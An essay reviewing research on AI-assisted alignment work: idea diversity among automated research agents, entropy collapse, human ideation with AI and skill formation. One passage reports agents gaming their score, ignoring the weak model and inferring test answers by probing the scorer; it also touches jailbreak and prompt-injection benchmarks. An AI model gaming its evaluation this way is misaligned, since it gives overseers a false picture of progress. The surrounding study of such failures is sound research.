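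In other respects an AI model is less restrictive than March's code. Its training data comes from far outside any one laboratory, so it can bring a researcher ideas from statistics or biology that no colleague would have suggested. This helps less with questions specific to alignment, since that small field produces most of the relevant writing itself. March's code has one answer to each question, while a researcher can ask a model for ten approaches, or for arguments against the approach the team has chosen. This adds variety only if the researcher asks and the ten approaches really differ. They may not, because AI research agents can converge on similar ideas.

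Researchers can also run experiments, whereas March's people never observe reality directly. A wrong answer from a model does little lasting damage if an agent can test it the same day. This is probably the most important difference, and it makes March's result a poor guide to work that a machine can score. The comparison is more useful for decisions about which problems matter, which may take years to test.

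Whether disagreement lasts until the next version of a model depends on how quickly people give in and how often companies retrain the model. Suppose a new version arrives every 13 weeks. If a researcher who disagrees with the current version has a 10% chance of giving in each week, about a quarter of disagreements will last until the next one. If the chance is 2%, about 77% will. Even then, the new version improves only if its developers can find the dissenters and tell which of them were right.

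### How much contact is best

People in March's simulation learn from each other only through the code. *Exploration and Exploitation in Complex Networks* (Fang, Lee and Schilling, 2006) removed the code and let people copy better-performing colleagues directly. It is a working paper that preceded their *Balancing Exploration and Exploitation Through Structural Design* (2010). The simulated organization had 280 people with beliefs about 100 dimensions of reality. Everyone started with links to six colleagues in the same subgroup, and the simulation then replaced some of these links with random ones to people in other subgroups.

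Organizations did best when about 10% of links crossed between subgroups. With more, people learned faster at first, but different ideas disappeared sooner and the final result was worse. With none, learning was slowest and the final result was worst, because a good idea could not leave the group that found it. A shared AI model might supply the missing links between isolated alignment teams. Between teams that already exchange ideas freely, it could have the same effect as too many links.

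The philosopher Kevin Zollman studied a similar question in 2007 and 2010, using simulated scientists who choose between two methods. *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (Rosenstock, O'Connor and Bruner, 2016) explains the model with doctors who choose between an old drug and a new one. Each doctor prescribes whichever drug seems better and learns from their own results and those of the colleagues they are in contact with. If the better drug happens to do badly at first and everyone sees the results, the hot stove effect can lead the whole group to abandon it. Zollman found that doctors who saw only two neighbors' results took longer to agree than doctors who saw everyone's, but were more likely to settle on the better drug.

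The usual historical example is stomach ulcers. Interest in a bacterial cause faded after the gastroenterologist Eddy Palmer reported in 1954 that he had found no bacteria in stomach tissue from more than 1,000 patients. The bacterial theory was right, but scholars dispute how much Palmer's paper contributed to its neglect.

Rosenstock and colleagues found that limited contact helps only under narrow conditions. In Zollman's original simulations, the two methods succeeded 50% and 50.1% of the time. With six scientists who each ran 1,000 trials per round, raising the better method's success rate to 51% reduced the advantage of limited contact to about two percentage points. At 53%, there was effectively no advantage. Limited contact also made little difference to accuracy in larger groups. With 100 scientists and the original success rates, it led to the better method every time, compared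 with 99.12% of the time under full contact, but agreement took an average of 1,977 rounds, compared with 20 under full contact.

Limited contact helped most when there were few researchers, each round produced little data, and the difference between the methods was small. Some alignment questions are like this. For example, only a handful of people may be working on a particular way of detecting deception, with few suitable models to test it on. Rosenstock and colleagues still consider reduced communication poor general advice. They recommend collecting more data, adding researchers, or having people sometimes test the option they currently think is worse. AI agents could help with all three when experiments are quick, so a laboratory could keep everyone connected and still avoid premature agreement.

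Rosenstock and colleagues do trust the finding that temporary disagreement helps a group reach the right conclusion. *Maintaining Transient Diversity Is a General Principle for Improving Collective Problem Solving* argues that many seemingly different things that help groups solve problems, including reluctance to change habits and errors in communication, work by prolonging this disagreement. The disagreement must eventually end for the group to make full use of the better method. *Better than Best* describes another way to prolong it. In its simulations, groups whose members copied a randomly chosen better solution could outperform groups whose members always copied the best one available.

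*Facts and Figuring* (Shore, Bernstein and Lazer, 2015) describes an experiment in which people in 16-person networks solved a complex problem. Dense clusters of contacts led members to gather more diverse information but discouraged them from producing diverse theories about it. An AI model that shares experimental results between teams might therefore pose less risk to exploration than one that also gives every team an interpretation of them.

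### Simulated scientists with an AI adviser

*Navigating Epistemic Monocultures in AI-Driven Science* (Fazelpour, O'Brien and Rubin, 2026) adds AI advice to a network model of 100 simulated researchers, each with a strategy made up of 20 yes-or-no decisions. In the main version, the value of each decision depends on nine others, so a change that improves one strategy may worsen another. This creates many strategies that no single change can improve, even though much better ones exist. Lazer and Friedman (2007) found that, on problems of this type, copying successful peers more readily brings faster gains at first but less exploration later. Fazelpour and colleagues reproduced that result.

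The AI can advise on 10 of the 20 decisions, the ones that represent computational work such as data analysis. The other 10 represent work such as designing a study with patients. In each round, a researcher usually has a 10% chance of looking to the most successful neighbor. Otherwise the researcher either asks the AI or tries changing one decision within their own expertise. The researcher adopts a change only if it helps, but a failed attempt still uses up the round.

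The basic AI advises everyone to copy all ten computational decisions of whoever is currently doing best. It resembles a version of March's code that learns immediately from the single best member. The AI reduced the diversity of strategies by 25% compared with communities without AI, on average over 1,000 runs per setting.

This loss was not always harmful. When the computational decisions depended mainly on each other, low or moderate use of the AI improved the final strategies. When they depended heavily on the other ten, the AI gave little or no lasting benefit, and frequent use made the final strategies worse. Researchers spent rounds on advice that did not suit the rest of their work, and so explored less on their own. Even when the advice suited their work, frequent use could make the community settle on a mediocre strategy too early.

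Writing efficient code for a well-defined alignment experiment can mostly be done separately from other decisions. Choosing how to train a deception detector is harder to separate, because the best choice depends on what kind of deception a future model might attempt. If every team gets the same advice, it could work well for the code but mislead many of them about the detector.

AI's long-term effect also depended on how much researchers could explore on their own. Communities whose members could explore only five of the 20 decisions alone gained early from the AI and kept a small benefit. Those whose members could explore 15 also gained early, but often ended up worse off than without AI. A field with broadly skilled researchers may therefore have more to lose from uniform advice, even though its first results with AI look good. According to McCombs School of Business' *AI*, Edward Anderson's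 research on business teams found a similar pattern, in which teams learn faster in the short term but organizational learning may suffer later.

Fazelpour and colleagues tested two alternatives. The first AI recommended the computational decisions of a random researcher from the top 10%. This helped when the two halves of the problem were separable, but when they were not, researchers could still receive unsuitable advice. The second AI found the single most useful computational change for each researcher's own strategy. It worked under a much wider range of conditions and, at low rates of use, preserved diversity or slightly increased it.

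That second adviser is very idealized because it can determine exactly how much each change would improve a particular researcher's work. Occasional random errors reduced its benefit only slightly, but a real AI model's errors may not be random. If the model misjudges what counts as evidence of honest behavior, it could give every team personalized advice based on the same mistake.

Personalized advice helped more when researchers concentrated their own exploration on decisions the AI could not advise on. In alignment research, that would mean spending the time agents save on choosing problems and interpreting results. A laboratory that rewards researchers for the number of experiments they complete gives them a reason to spend that time running more experiments instead.

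## Experiments on the diversity of ideas

The people in March's simulation become alike by learning from a shared code, but AI agents that are copies of one model begin alike, so a team of them might explore little from the start. The closest test of this in alignment research is Anthropic's April 2026 experiment, in which agents called automated alignment researchers (AARs) far outscored two human researchers at getting a strong model to learn from a weak one.

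### Nine agents and one score

In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave the agents a small version of a problem people may face in supervising AI systems smarter than themselves. A weak model with half a billion parameters stands in for the human supervisor. It labels examples, often wrongly, and a strong model about eight times larger learns from those labels. On the main task, each label indicates which of two chat responses is better. The agents had to find a training method that would make the strong model perform as well as if it had learned from correct labels.

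The score, the share of the gap closed, is called performance gap recovered (PGR):

PGR = (accuracy with the new method − weak model's accuracy) / (accuracy with correct labels − weak model's accuracy)

For example, suppose the weak model is right 60% of the time and the strong model would reach 80% with correct labels. A method that gets the strong model to 75% has a PGR of 0.75, and one that gets it to 60% has a PGR of 0.

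The two researchers reached a PGR of 0.23 after a week of tuning four methods from earlier papers, so their score is a modest benchmark. The nine agents, all copies of Claude Opus 4.6, reached 0.97 in five days. They worked 800 hours in total, at about $22 an hour. Each agent had its own workspace, but all nine posted findings to a shared forum and could download each other's code. They could also submit unlimited attempts for scoring.

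In Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), the best method carried over to other data, with a PGR of 0.94 on math and 0.47 on coding. The second-best worked on math but made coding results worse. Wen and colleagues also tried one method on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system. It gained half a point, which is within the noise, and they suspect that they adapted it poorly. Anthropic's summary describes the tested method as the agents' most effective, but in the full report it is one that had scored 0.78, so the 0.97 method may not have been tested on the production system. Wen and colleagues also note that the agents' ideas tend to exploit features of the particular models and data the agents worked with.

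### Entropy collapse

The 0.97 came from a team in which each agent had a different, deliberately vague starting direction, such as using interpretability tools or reweighting the training data. For comparison, a second team of nine started with no directions.

To track variety, Claude sorted every idea into one of eleven families: self-training, ensembles, distillation, data filtering, confidence weighting, loss functions, unsupervised elicitation, curriculum, model internals, evolutionary methods, and other. At each step, the researchers calculated the Shannon entropy of the families the agents were working in:

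*H* = −Σ *p*ᵢ log₂ *p*ᵢ

Here *p*ᵢ is the share of agents working in family *i*, and the result is in bits. Entropy is 0 when every agent works in the same family and highest when they spread out evenly. Nine agents in nine families have an entropy of log₂ 9, or about 3.17 bits. If seven agents work in one family and one in each of two others, the entropy is

(7/9) × log₂(9/7) + 2 × (1/9) × log₂ 9 ≈ 0.28 + 0.70 ≈ 0.99 bits.

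Raising 2 to the power of the entropy gives the number of equally popular families that would be just as diverse, which is nine in the first case and about two in the second.

The undirected agents soon concentrated on a few families of ideas, such as self-training. Wen and colleagues call this entropy collapse. The directed agents stayed spread out, improved faster and finished with a higher score. The undirected team missed much of the possible gain by converging, but it still reached almost three times the score of the two human researchers.

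This is suggestive evidence from very few runs. The published comparison has one team of each kind, and agents on a team read each other's findings, so the nine agents aren't independent trials. The starting directions may also have helped because they were good hints, regardless of whether they kept the agents apart. Giving all nine agents the same hint would have separated these explanations. The entropy also depends on Claude's labels and on how broad the families are, so nine quite different ideas would have an entropy of 0 if they were all labeled self-training.

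Other forms of guidance made results worse. When Claude wrote a large pool of specific ideas in advance, the pool was also skewed toward self-training, and agents that worked from it did much worse. Extra rounds of sampling and debate reduced the skew but didn't remove it. Agents given a fixed workflow, from proposing ideas through planning and coding to a full training run, also did worse than agents without one. Without a workflow, agents first ran a small experiment to test an idea's main assumption, and ran full training only if the assumption held.

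Agents with this freedom could also avoid some of the hot stove effect. A search program that uses only scores may abandon a whole direction after one bad result. An agent can read the training logs, find that the settings were wrong, and retry the idea. These lessons come from development runs that the team didn't validate at full scale, but they suggest agents benefit from being told roughly where to start and not how to proceed.

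### The August follow-up

A larger study from the same program did measure diversity, and its results are less favorable to starting directions. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner had agents use training to correct ten failures in small models, including deception, sycophancy (caving to a user's stated beliefs) and power seeking. Five copies of Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each failure for up to 48 hours. The score combined results on three to five public benchmarks. The agents proposed 1,601 methods across all ten failures.

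The agents converged strongly on similar methods. On sycophancy, 98% of the methods trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers. On power seeking, 95% used preference optimization, which trains a model on pairs of better and worse responses. Anthropic writes in a summary that the agents mostly adopted methods favored in the research literature and then improved them. On two of the failures, though, the agents switched to another kind of training when it began to work better.

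How widely the agents explored had no clear relationship to how well they scored. Their scores reached about four-fifths of the final value in the first quarter of a run, while average entropy stayed near half its maximum and declined slightly. Chen, Wen and Kirchner call the early part of a run its productive, exploratory phase. But early gains are usually the easiest, and average entropy fell too little to explain why progress slowed.

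They also ran an experiment closer to the April comparison, using jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's refusals. Seven teams of five agents got no human guidance, seven got one researcher's idea to share, and seven got a different researcher's idea for each agent. The different ideas widened the search at first, to 1.9 bits compared with 1.5 for a shared idea, but this advantage disappeared within about 20 methods. By the second half of the run, all three kinds of team were near 0.4 bits out of a possible 3, which is roughly the entropy of eleven methods when ten belong to one family. The unguided teams finished slightly ahead, but within the margin of error.

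With 21 runs, this is stronger evidence than the April comparison, although it covers only one failure in one small model. The results may differ because the August agents had to begin by implementing a specific proposal, whereas the April agents had only a vague direction. It may also matter that the August agents all read the same survey of earlier research and worked on a problem with well-known solutions. Different starting points don't guarantee lasting variety among agents that can see which method is working best.

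A novelty requirement changed the search more. In two extra runs, another model had to rate a method as surprising before an agent could train it. The winning methods were much more novel, and their benchmark scores matched or beat those of the ordinary runs. The methods were then tested with Petri, an automated audit that tests a model in open-ended conversations. The novel method was much safer than the ordinary one on power seeking, but on sycophancy it was less safe and barely improved on the untrained model. Two runs are too few to show which result is typical, but they show that methods with similar scores can differ greatly in ways the benchmark doesn't measure. A team that has settled on one family of methods is less likely to discover these differences.

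### When diversity improves results

The best evidence that diversity itself helps agents comes from machine-learning contests. *What Does It Take to Be a Good AI Research Agent?* (Audran-Reiss, Armengol-Estapé et al., 2025) examined 11,000 attempts at 75 such contests. Agents whose first few ideas used a wider range of model types won medals more often. This could be because better models have more varied ideas, so the researchers also ran an experiment telling some agents to propose similar ideas. The share of attempts that won a medal fell by 6.9 percentage points with one agent design and 8.4 with another. The new instructions also dropped a cue to start with a simple solution and build up, which may explain part of the fall.

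Training models on the results of their own ideas can reduce diversity. In *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research*, Si, Yang and colleagues (2026) built a system that automatically tests a model's ideas for training a small language model faster. They used reinforcement learning to reward the model for ideas that worked. Two simple ideas accounted for 51 of 128 proposals at the start and 119 by the end. The average result improved, but the best one did not. A company that trains its research agents this way could see its average result improve steadily without becoming more likely to make a breakthrough.

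How training affects the diversity of a model's ideas depends on what the training encourages. *Reinforcing Agentic Creativity in Scientific Ideation with Night Science* (2026) describes a small model whose training included early exposure to unfamiliar behaviors. Its proposals covered more kinds of contribution than before and more kinds of research, where its coverage score rose from 0.74 to 0.94 out of 1. Coverage fell when the researchers removed the unfamiliar behaviors from training. The experiment measured proposals, not completed research, but it shows that training doesn't have to narrow a model's ideas.

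Adding more agents does little to increase the diversity of ideas. In *Diversity Collapse in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Chen, Tong and colleagues, 2026), groups of agents discussed and wrote more than 10,000 research proposals. As groups grew from three agents to seven, the effective number of distinct ideas per agent fell from 1.03 to 0.47. Multiplying by group size gives a total of about 3.1 distinct ideas for three agents and 3.3 for seven. In *Exploring Design of Multi-Agent LLM Dialogues for Research Ideation* (2025), going from one critic to three raised the share of non-duplicate ideas only from 0.77 to 0.80.

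How the agents communicated mattered more. They began with the most varied ideas when each wrote alone before any discussion, and splitting them into subgroups kept them criticizing each other for longer. Groups of agents playing junior researchers produced the equivalent of about eight distinct proposals, while groups playing experts from different fields produced fewer than five. An AI judge rated the experts' proposals higher, at 8.5 out of 10 compared with 7.9. The same model played all these roles, so the result is weak evidence about human juniors. In a further test where all agents spoke as equals, the "senior" ones were more diverse, so Chen, Tong and colleagues attributed the experts' lower diversity to the combination of expertise and hierarchy.

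Isolating agents may also make them less effective. When Chen, Wen and Kirchner removed the forum where agents shared results on sycophancy, the agents closed 17% of the safety gap, down from 23%. Each setup was run only once, so the difference could be chance. But it makes sense that sharing would help when agents can use a reliable score to decide which findings to copy.

### Whether volume can replace taste

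Anthropic suggests that the volume of ideas might compensate for a lack of research taste. If experiments are cheap enough, agents could find by brute force what a researcher with excellent taste would have found directly. They might also succeed in directions that such a researcher would have given up on. Wen and colleagues say that agents succeeded in many directions the researchers had expected to fail. They add that if taste only means choosing directions that turn out well, it is debatable whether research needs taste or just diversity.

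The August study supports this argument for problems with a score. The researchers collected 30 ideas from 28 people with experience in AI safety, covering seven of the ten failures. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. This is fair evidence of what many attempts can achieve, but it is a poor comparison of judgment because the humans couldn't revise their ideas after seeing a score, while the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts.

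In Si and colleagues' experiment, generating many ideas had limits even when the ideas could be scored. After ten rounds of 80 ideas, the best AI idea cut a small model's training time from 35.9 minutes to 19.7, while the best human entry on a public leaderboard took 2.1 minutes. On a second task, the best AI idea narrowly beat the best student in a Stanford class, with 69.4% accuracy compared with 68.8%. The models that generated the ideas date from 2025, so newer ones might close the gap in training time. A search that learned from earlier results also did much better than generating the same number of ideas at once, so some of the apparent benefit of volume comes from feedback.

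Many alignment problems offer no such feedback. Anthropic's examples are forecasting the risks of future systems and detecting when a model is deceptive. A calculation with invented numbers shows why feedback matters. Suppose 10% of an experienced researcher's ideas are good, compared with 1% of the agents' ideas, but the researcher can try only 10 while the agents try 200. If a score reliably identifies good ideas, the agents have an 87% chance of finding at least one, compared with 65% for the researcher.

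Now suppose there is no score, and a reviewer approves 90% of good ideas but also 10% of bad ones. Half of the researcher's approved ideas will be good, but only about 8% of the agents' roughly 22 approved ideas will be. For half of the agents' approved ideas to be good, the reviewer would have to approve fewer than 1% of the bad ones. In this case, the larger volume of ideas moves the need for taste from choosing ideas to judging them, and makes the judging harder.

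More reviewers would help if they made different mistakes. With three independent reviewers who all had to approve, about 88% of the agents' approved ideas would be good. But if the reviewers were copies of one model and made the same mistakes, the second and third would add nothing.

In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) at the UK's AI Security Institute argue that AI agents are likely to share mistakes. They focus on tasks that have no clear criteria and on which human judgment is systematically wrong. They include deciding how to divide resources between research directions, which is part of strategic taste. Agents that learn from human approval will tend to make the errors people are least likely to notice. Agents with the same weights and training data are also likely to make similar errors, so a large body of AI research may contain much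 less independent evidence than it appears to. The paper doesn't test this argument experimentally, and human researchers share biases too.

Some experimental evidence suggests that people misjudge AI ideas before seeing results. *Ground, Iterate, Trace* (2026) describes a 2024 study by Chenglei Si and colleagues in which experts rated AI research ideas as more novel than human ones but slightly less feasible. In the follow-up, *The Ideation-Execution Gap* (2025), researchers carried out ideas from both sources, and ratings then fell much further for the AI ideas than for the human ones. A reviewer choosing from hundreds of AI proposals by how promising they sound would probably choose many that fail.

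Anthropic accepts that evaluation may become the main bottleneck, but hopes that better weak-to-strong methods could eventually train agents to assess problems that have no score. Until then, someone has to design each score, and a large search will find its weaknesses. In April, one agent ignored the weak model and had the strong one pick the most common answer to each math problem. Others worked out test answers by changing one prediction at a time and watching the score. The researchers caught these tricks. A less obvious failure occurred in August, when agents tried to improve results on a single benchmark for prompt injection, in which outside text overrides a model's instructions. Their best method closed 71% of the gap on that benchmark but only 2% on a second, and it made the model worse on a third.

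### People who generate ideas with AI

Human researchers still choose most research directions, so it also matters whether AI narrows people's ideas. The usual starting point is Doshi and Hauser's 2024 experiment on short stories, in which access to AI ideas improved the ratings of individual stories but made the stories more alike, as *Diversifying Personalized Research Ideation against AI-Induced Homogenization* (2026) describes. The change was small, from about 90.0 to 90.8 on the study's similarity measure for writers who received one AI idea, but unlikely to be due to chance.

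Later experiments mostly agree. *Generative AI and Creativity* (2025) combined six of them, with 1,017 participants, and found that ideas were 0.86 standard deviations less diverse when people worked with AI. The plausible range is 0.40 to 1.33, so the direction of the effect is clearer than its size. The reduction appeared larger among academic participants (1.26), but with a much wider margin of error. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) describes the most extreme case, a reanalysis in which only 6% of ChatGPT's ideas for toys were unique, compared with 100% of the human ideas.

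The same review covers a study of 52,000 chess players who used AI to analyze their games. The AI's feedback improved their play, but they converged on similar openings. This evidence is useful because it comes from real use rather than a brief experimental task. However, chess has a clear score, so players may converge partly because they have correctly learned which openings are better. Researchers who converge on a way of measuring honesty in AI models would have no similarly clear score to show whether their method is better.

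The narrowing seems to depend on how the AI presents its ideas. *Diverse AI Personas Can Mitigate the Homogenization Effect in Human-AI Collaborative Ideation* (2025) modified Doshi and Hauser's experiment so that the suggestions came from AI models playing a range of characters. Stories written with these suggestions were no more alike than stories written without AI. The experiment had 97 stories instead of the original 293, so its estimates are less precise, but they are low enough that an effect as large as the original is unlikely. In *Partnering with Generative AI* (2025), people's ideas became less diverse when the model led the work or offered suggestions, but not when people led the work in a mode based on questions.

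How people divide the work with AI also affects diversity. *AI and Its Impact on Creativity and Diversity* (2026) compared several ways of producing ideas for new products. People working without AI produced the most diverse ideas. The next most diverse came from having a person identify the problem and the AI propose a different solution to it. To the researchers' surprise, asking the AI to make existing ideas bolder greatly reduced diversity, apparently because the bolder versions were unusual in similar ways.

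These tasks are much shorter than a research project. Someone who spends months on a question has time to reject a model's first suggestion, and will also get results, which someone inventing a toy never does. But researchers choose their question at the start, before they have any results, and the product experiment found that choice the most worth leaving to people.

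## Experiments on learning a skill with AI help

AI now does some of the work that novice researchers used to learn from. Experiments, mostly on programmers and students, have tested the simpler question of whether people learn less from a task when AI helps them do it. The results depend heavily on how participants used the AI.

### Programmers learning a new library

The experiment closest to everyday work in an AI laboratory comes from Anthropic. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) gave 52 software engineers two short tasks using Trio, a Python library for programs that do several things at once. None of them had used Trio. A randomly chosen half had a chat assistant, based on OpenAI's GPT-4o, that could see their code and write the full solution on request. The other half had only the instructions and web search. The researchers gave everyone up to 35 minutes and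 told them to work as fast as they could.

Afterwards, everyone took a quiz without AI on debugging, reading code and the ideas behind the library. According to Anthropic, the AI group averaged 50% and the other group 67%. The paper reports a gap of 4.15 points out of 27, which is about 15 percentage points rather than the 17 implied by those averages. If AI made no difference, a gap this large would arise by chance about 1% of the time. The AI group finished about two minutes sooner, which was not a statistically significant difference, although four people without AI ran out of time on the second task.

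Anthropic describes the participants as mostly junior, but more than half had been coding for at least seven years. The AI group scored lower at every level of experience. The result therefore applies to experienced engineers learning something new as well as to junior ones.

The gap was largest for debugging and smallest for code reading. Shen and Tamkin think this is because people without AI ran into more errors, typically three compared with one in the AI group. Some of these errors occur only when a programmer has misunderstood how Trio works, so fixing them taught people what the quiz tested. The breakdown by skill is weaker evidence than the overall gap because it was not part of the original analysis plan.

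Shen and Tamkin also watched the screen recordings and sorted most of the AI group by how they had used the assistant:

| Use of the assistant | People | Average quiz score | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write code, then asked questions to understand the code | 2 | 86% | 24 min |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 68% | 24 min |
| Asked only about concepts and fixed their own errors | 7 | 65% | 22 min |
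| Had it write everything | 4 | 39% | 19.5 min |
| Started with questions, then handed over the work | 4 | 35% | 22 min |
| Repeatedly asked it to fix or check their code | 4 | 24% | 31 min |

People who asked only about concepts scored about as well as people without AI. Those who relied on the assistant for debugging learned the least and took the longest. But these groups are tiny, and people chose how to use the assistant, so those who asked for explanations may have been more curious or more able to begin with.

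Coding agents require less work from their users than a chat assistant does, so Shen and Tamkin expected them to harm learning more. In *(Im)Paired Programming*, Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026) tested an agent with 54 computer science students, including some doctoral students. Each student built a web version of a game similar to tic-tac-toe. Half, chosen at random, used an agent that edited their code directly. The others used a chatbot that gave only short, generic snippets, so they had to write the program themselves.

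The agent's users produced better programs but scored more than 0.8 standard deviations lower on questions about their own code. When both groups then had to extend their programs using only the chatbot, they did about equally well, even though the agent's users started with better code. Among people whose first programs were equally good, those who had used the agent did worse at extending them.

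*Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT* found a similar trade-off. In this 2026 experiment, students with AI scored 89% on a coding assessment, compared with 69% for students without it, but the AI group recalled less of the content right afterwards (41% compared with 53%).

### Tutors that answer and tutors that hint

Many students now learn with chatbots, so education researchers have run larger and longer trials. In *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024) ran a trial with nearly a thousand high school students in Turkey who were practicing math. One group used a plain chatbot based on GPT-4, a second used a version with safeguards, which gave teacher-designed hints and withheld the answers, and a third had no AI.

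During practice, the plain chatbot raised grades by 48% and the hint-giving tutor raised them by 127%. On a later exam without AI, students who had practiced with the plain chatbot scored 17% lower than students who had never had AI. The tutor's safeguards removed most of this harm, but students who had practiced with the tutor showed no gain on the exam comparable to their gain in practice. Performance with AI was therefore a poor guide to what students had learned.

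Knowledge at Wharton reports that students who used AI in this trial were too optimistic about their learning. Programmers seem to have judged their learning more accurately. In Shen and Tamkin's study, the AI group reported learning less, and some said they had been lazy. In Balepur and colleagues' experiment, people who used the agent also recognized that they understood their code less well, but they still preferred the agent.

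AI tutoring can also improve learning. A November 2026 review by Walker, Fesler and colleagues at Stanford describes a trial with 1,423 students in Sierra Leone. For eight weeks, teachers used a version of Google's Gemini designed for guided learning in half of their math lessons. Students worked in pairs toward goals the teacher had set and then discussed the work in class. Their math scores rose by 0.258 standard deviations compared with those of students who had ordinary lessons. The trial tested the AI, pair work and class discussions together, so the pair work and discussions may have contributed as much as the AI.

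In *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025), 165 students in British schools learned math by chatting with either a human tutor or an AI tutor whose messages a human checked before sending. Students with the AI did at least as well, and they were better at applying what they had learned to new topics, which is closer to research judgment than recalling facts is.

An ordinary chatbot can help too. Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, gave 211 American undergraduates up to 35 minutes to study an unfamiliar subject, such as gene editing, and write an essay about it. Students allowed to use AI scored 7.2 percentage points higher on a test immediately afterwards and 3.9 points higher a week later, both times without AI. Most of those who used it asked for explanations. The few who had it write for them (fewer than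 ten, going by the study's percentages) submitted better essays, but this advantage had disappeared when they wrote another essay without AI a week later.

Contractor and Reyes gave everyone the same amount of time. Outside an experiment, people can use AI to finish early. In a Brazilian trial that Walker and colleagues cover, business students who prepared a presentation with ChatGPT spent 3.2 hours on it, while students without AI spent 5.8 hours. The ChatGPT group scored lower on a surprise test 45 days later, possibly in part because they had studied less. A junior researcher whose agents finish a project early will often have to start the next project instead of studying the completed one.

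### Whether it matters who does the reasoning

These results suggest that who does the reasoning affects learning more than whether AI is present. The Stanford review found 52 studies that could establish cause and effect, 42 of them on tools for students. It concludes that AI is more likely to help when students use it to understand something than when they have it produce work for them, although neither use consistently improves learning.

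Experiments in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) illustrate a weakness in much of the evidence for this pattern. In one experiment, adults worked on 11 fraction problems, and some of them had an AI assistant that knew the answers. Everyone then attempted three more problems without help. Those who had used the assistant solved 71% of these final problems, compared with 77% for those who had never had it. Among the assistant's users, those who had mainly asked for answers solved 65%, while those who had asked for hints solved 76%.

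This is weaker support for doing one's own reasoning than it looks. People who had the assistant and ignored it solved 89%, compared with 77% for people who never had it. Ignoring an assistant can't teach anyone more about fractions than not having one, so the people who ignored it were probably more able or more motivated, and the people who asked for answers may have been less so. A short test beforehand showed no significant difference between the groups, but it had only three easy problems.

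Experiments that assign the kind of help at random avoid this problem. The experiment by Balepur and colleagues is the most direct, because both groups had AI and the main difference was who wrote the code. Bastani and colleagues also assigned the two chatbots at random, but the better one had both hints from teachers and a rule against giving answers, and either could explain its advantage.

Other random assignments gave results that don't fit the pattern well. The Stanford review describes these trials:

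- Cao and colleagues (2026) gave 199 American college students feedback on practice tasks. Students who immediately received the answer and an explanation later scored higher than students who first received encouragement and hints.
- Singh and colleagues (2026) had 97 graduate students in data science write hints about errors in code. Some could use AI hints only after writing their own. This improved the hints they wrote, but they scored no better on a later test than students who had AI from the start or not at all.
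- Fischer and colleagues (2025) made some of 334 German university students wait ten minutes before using a chatbot to study economics. They learned less than students who could use it immediately, although more than students with only a textbook.

Explanations probably account for some of this. A learner who tries a problem and then reads why the answer is right is still reasoning about it. Hints can also waste time when a learner lacks the knowledge to use them. The pattern seems broadly right, but the evidence doesn't support a rule that AI must always withhold answers. Learners need to work out why something is true at some point, and an assistant that quietly fixes every error removes the occasion to do so.

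### Skill loss and skill non-formation

AI can cause skill loss, where someone gets worse at a skill they already had, or skill non-formation, where a novice never acquires the skill. One study reports skill loss among experienced doctors who perform endoscopies. Shen and Tamkin's experiment was about non-formation, since none of the participants knew Trio at the start.

The fraction experiments are harder to classify. The participants already knew how to work with fractions and would not have forgotten how in 15 minutes. Those who had used AI may have missed useful practice or become less willing to make an effort. In an earlier version of the experiment, they skipped 20% of the final problems, compared with 11% for the others. But more people with weak skills may have stayed in the AI group in that version, and the difference in skipping was no longer statistically significant once the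 researchers corrected for this.

The distinction matters because it is harder to notice that a skill never formed than that it was lost. A laboratory can notice skill loss by comparing someone's work with what they used to do unaided, and the person may remember enough to relearn the skill quickly. A novice has no earlier work to compare with, so the laboratory would need another group of novices who had trained without AI, and such a group may soon not exist.

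Ordinary productivity measures won't reveal the problem either. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) points out that records of AI use at work capture people's use of existing skills much more readily than their development of new ones. Output per engineer, for example, can rise for years while senior staff supply the judgment and junior staff acquire little of it.

The same AI tool can also affect senior and junior people differently. Contractor and Reyes describe a 2026 study by Autor and colleagues in which patent lawyers used an AI assistant to draft documents. After using it, senior lawyers did better work on their own, but junior lawyers did not. Perhaps the senior lawyers knew enough to recognize what was good about a draft and learn from it. If research works the same way, senior researchers' good experiences with AI are weak evidence that it helps novices.

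### From quizzes to research taste

No published experiment appears to have tested whether working with AI improves or weakens the research judgment of doctoral students or research fellows. The nearest studies measure something else:

- *Dr. Claw* (2026) had seven doctoral students in AI use a research assistant. Raters scored the work they produced with it, not their later judgment without it.
- *How Researchers Navigate Accountability, Transparency, and Trust When Using AI Tools* (2026) observed 15 researchers, including 11 doctoral students, as they thought aloud while using AI. Many had learned to do research before such tools were common, and there was no comparison group.
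- *Think Before You Accept* (2026) describes an experiment in which students decided which of eight AI suggestions to use in their own proposals. Four suggestions were sound and four had flaws. This tests judgment about AI advice, but not whether that judgment develops over time.
- In a German trial that the Stanford review covers, 65 student teachers spent five minutes refining a research question with a chatbot. Those whose chatbot asked them questions felt that it supported their critical thinking more. This was a measure of their impressions, not of whether they chose better research questions.

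Taste would be difficult to measure even with willing participants, because experts would have to judge the novices' choices, and the experts' own standards may shift. Zhang, Wang and Chen (2025), in *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation*, had scientists rate research ideas in two sessions to see whether their standards stayed the same. If judges' standards drift, as the title indicates, a novice's taste could appear to improve or decline when it hasn't changed.

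The existing experiments are also short compared with the years it takes to develop taste. Chung, Zhang and colleagues (2026) note in *Effective Personalized AI Tutors via LLM-Guided Reinforcement Learning* that 31 of 44 earlier studies of learning with ChatGPT lasted eight weeks or less. Their trial followed 770 high school students in Taipei through a five-month programming course. All the students had the same AI tutor, but for half of them an algorithm chose practice problems of suitable difficulty. This raised their scores on a final exam without AI by 0.15 standard deviations. The trial shows that AI can help by choosing what a learner works on, as a mentor might. It did not test whether students learned more than they would have without AI.

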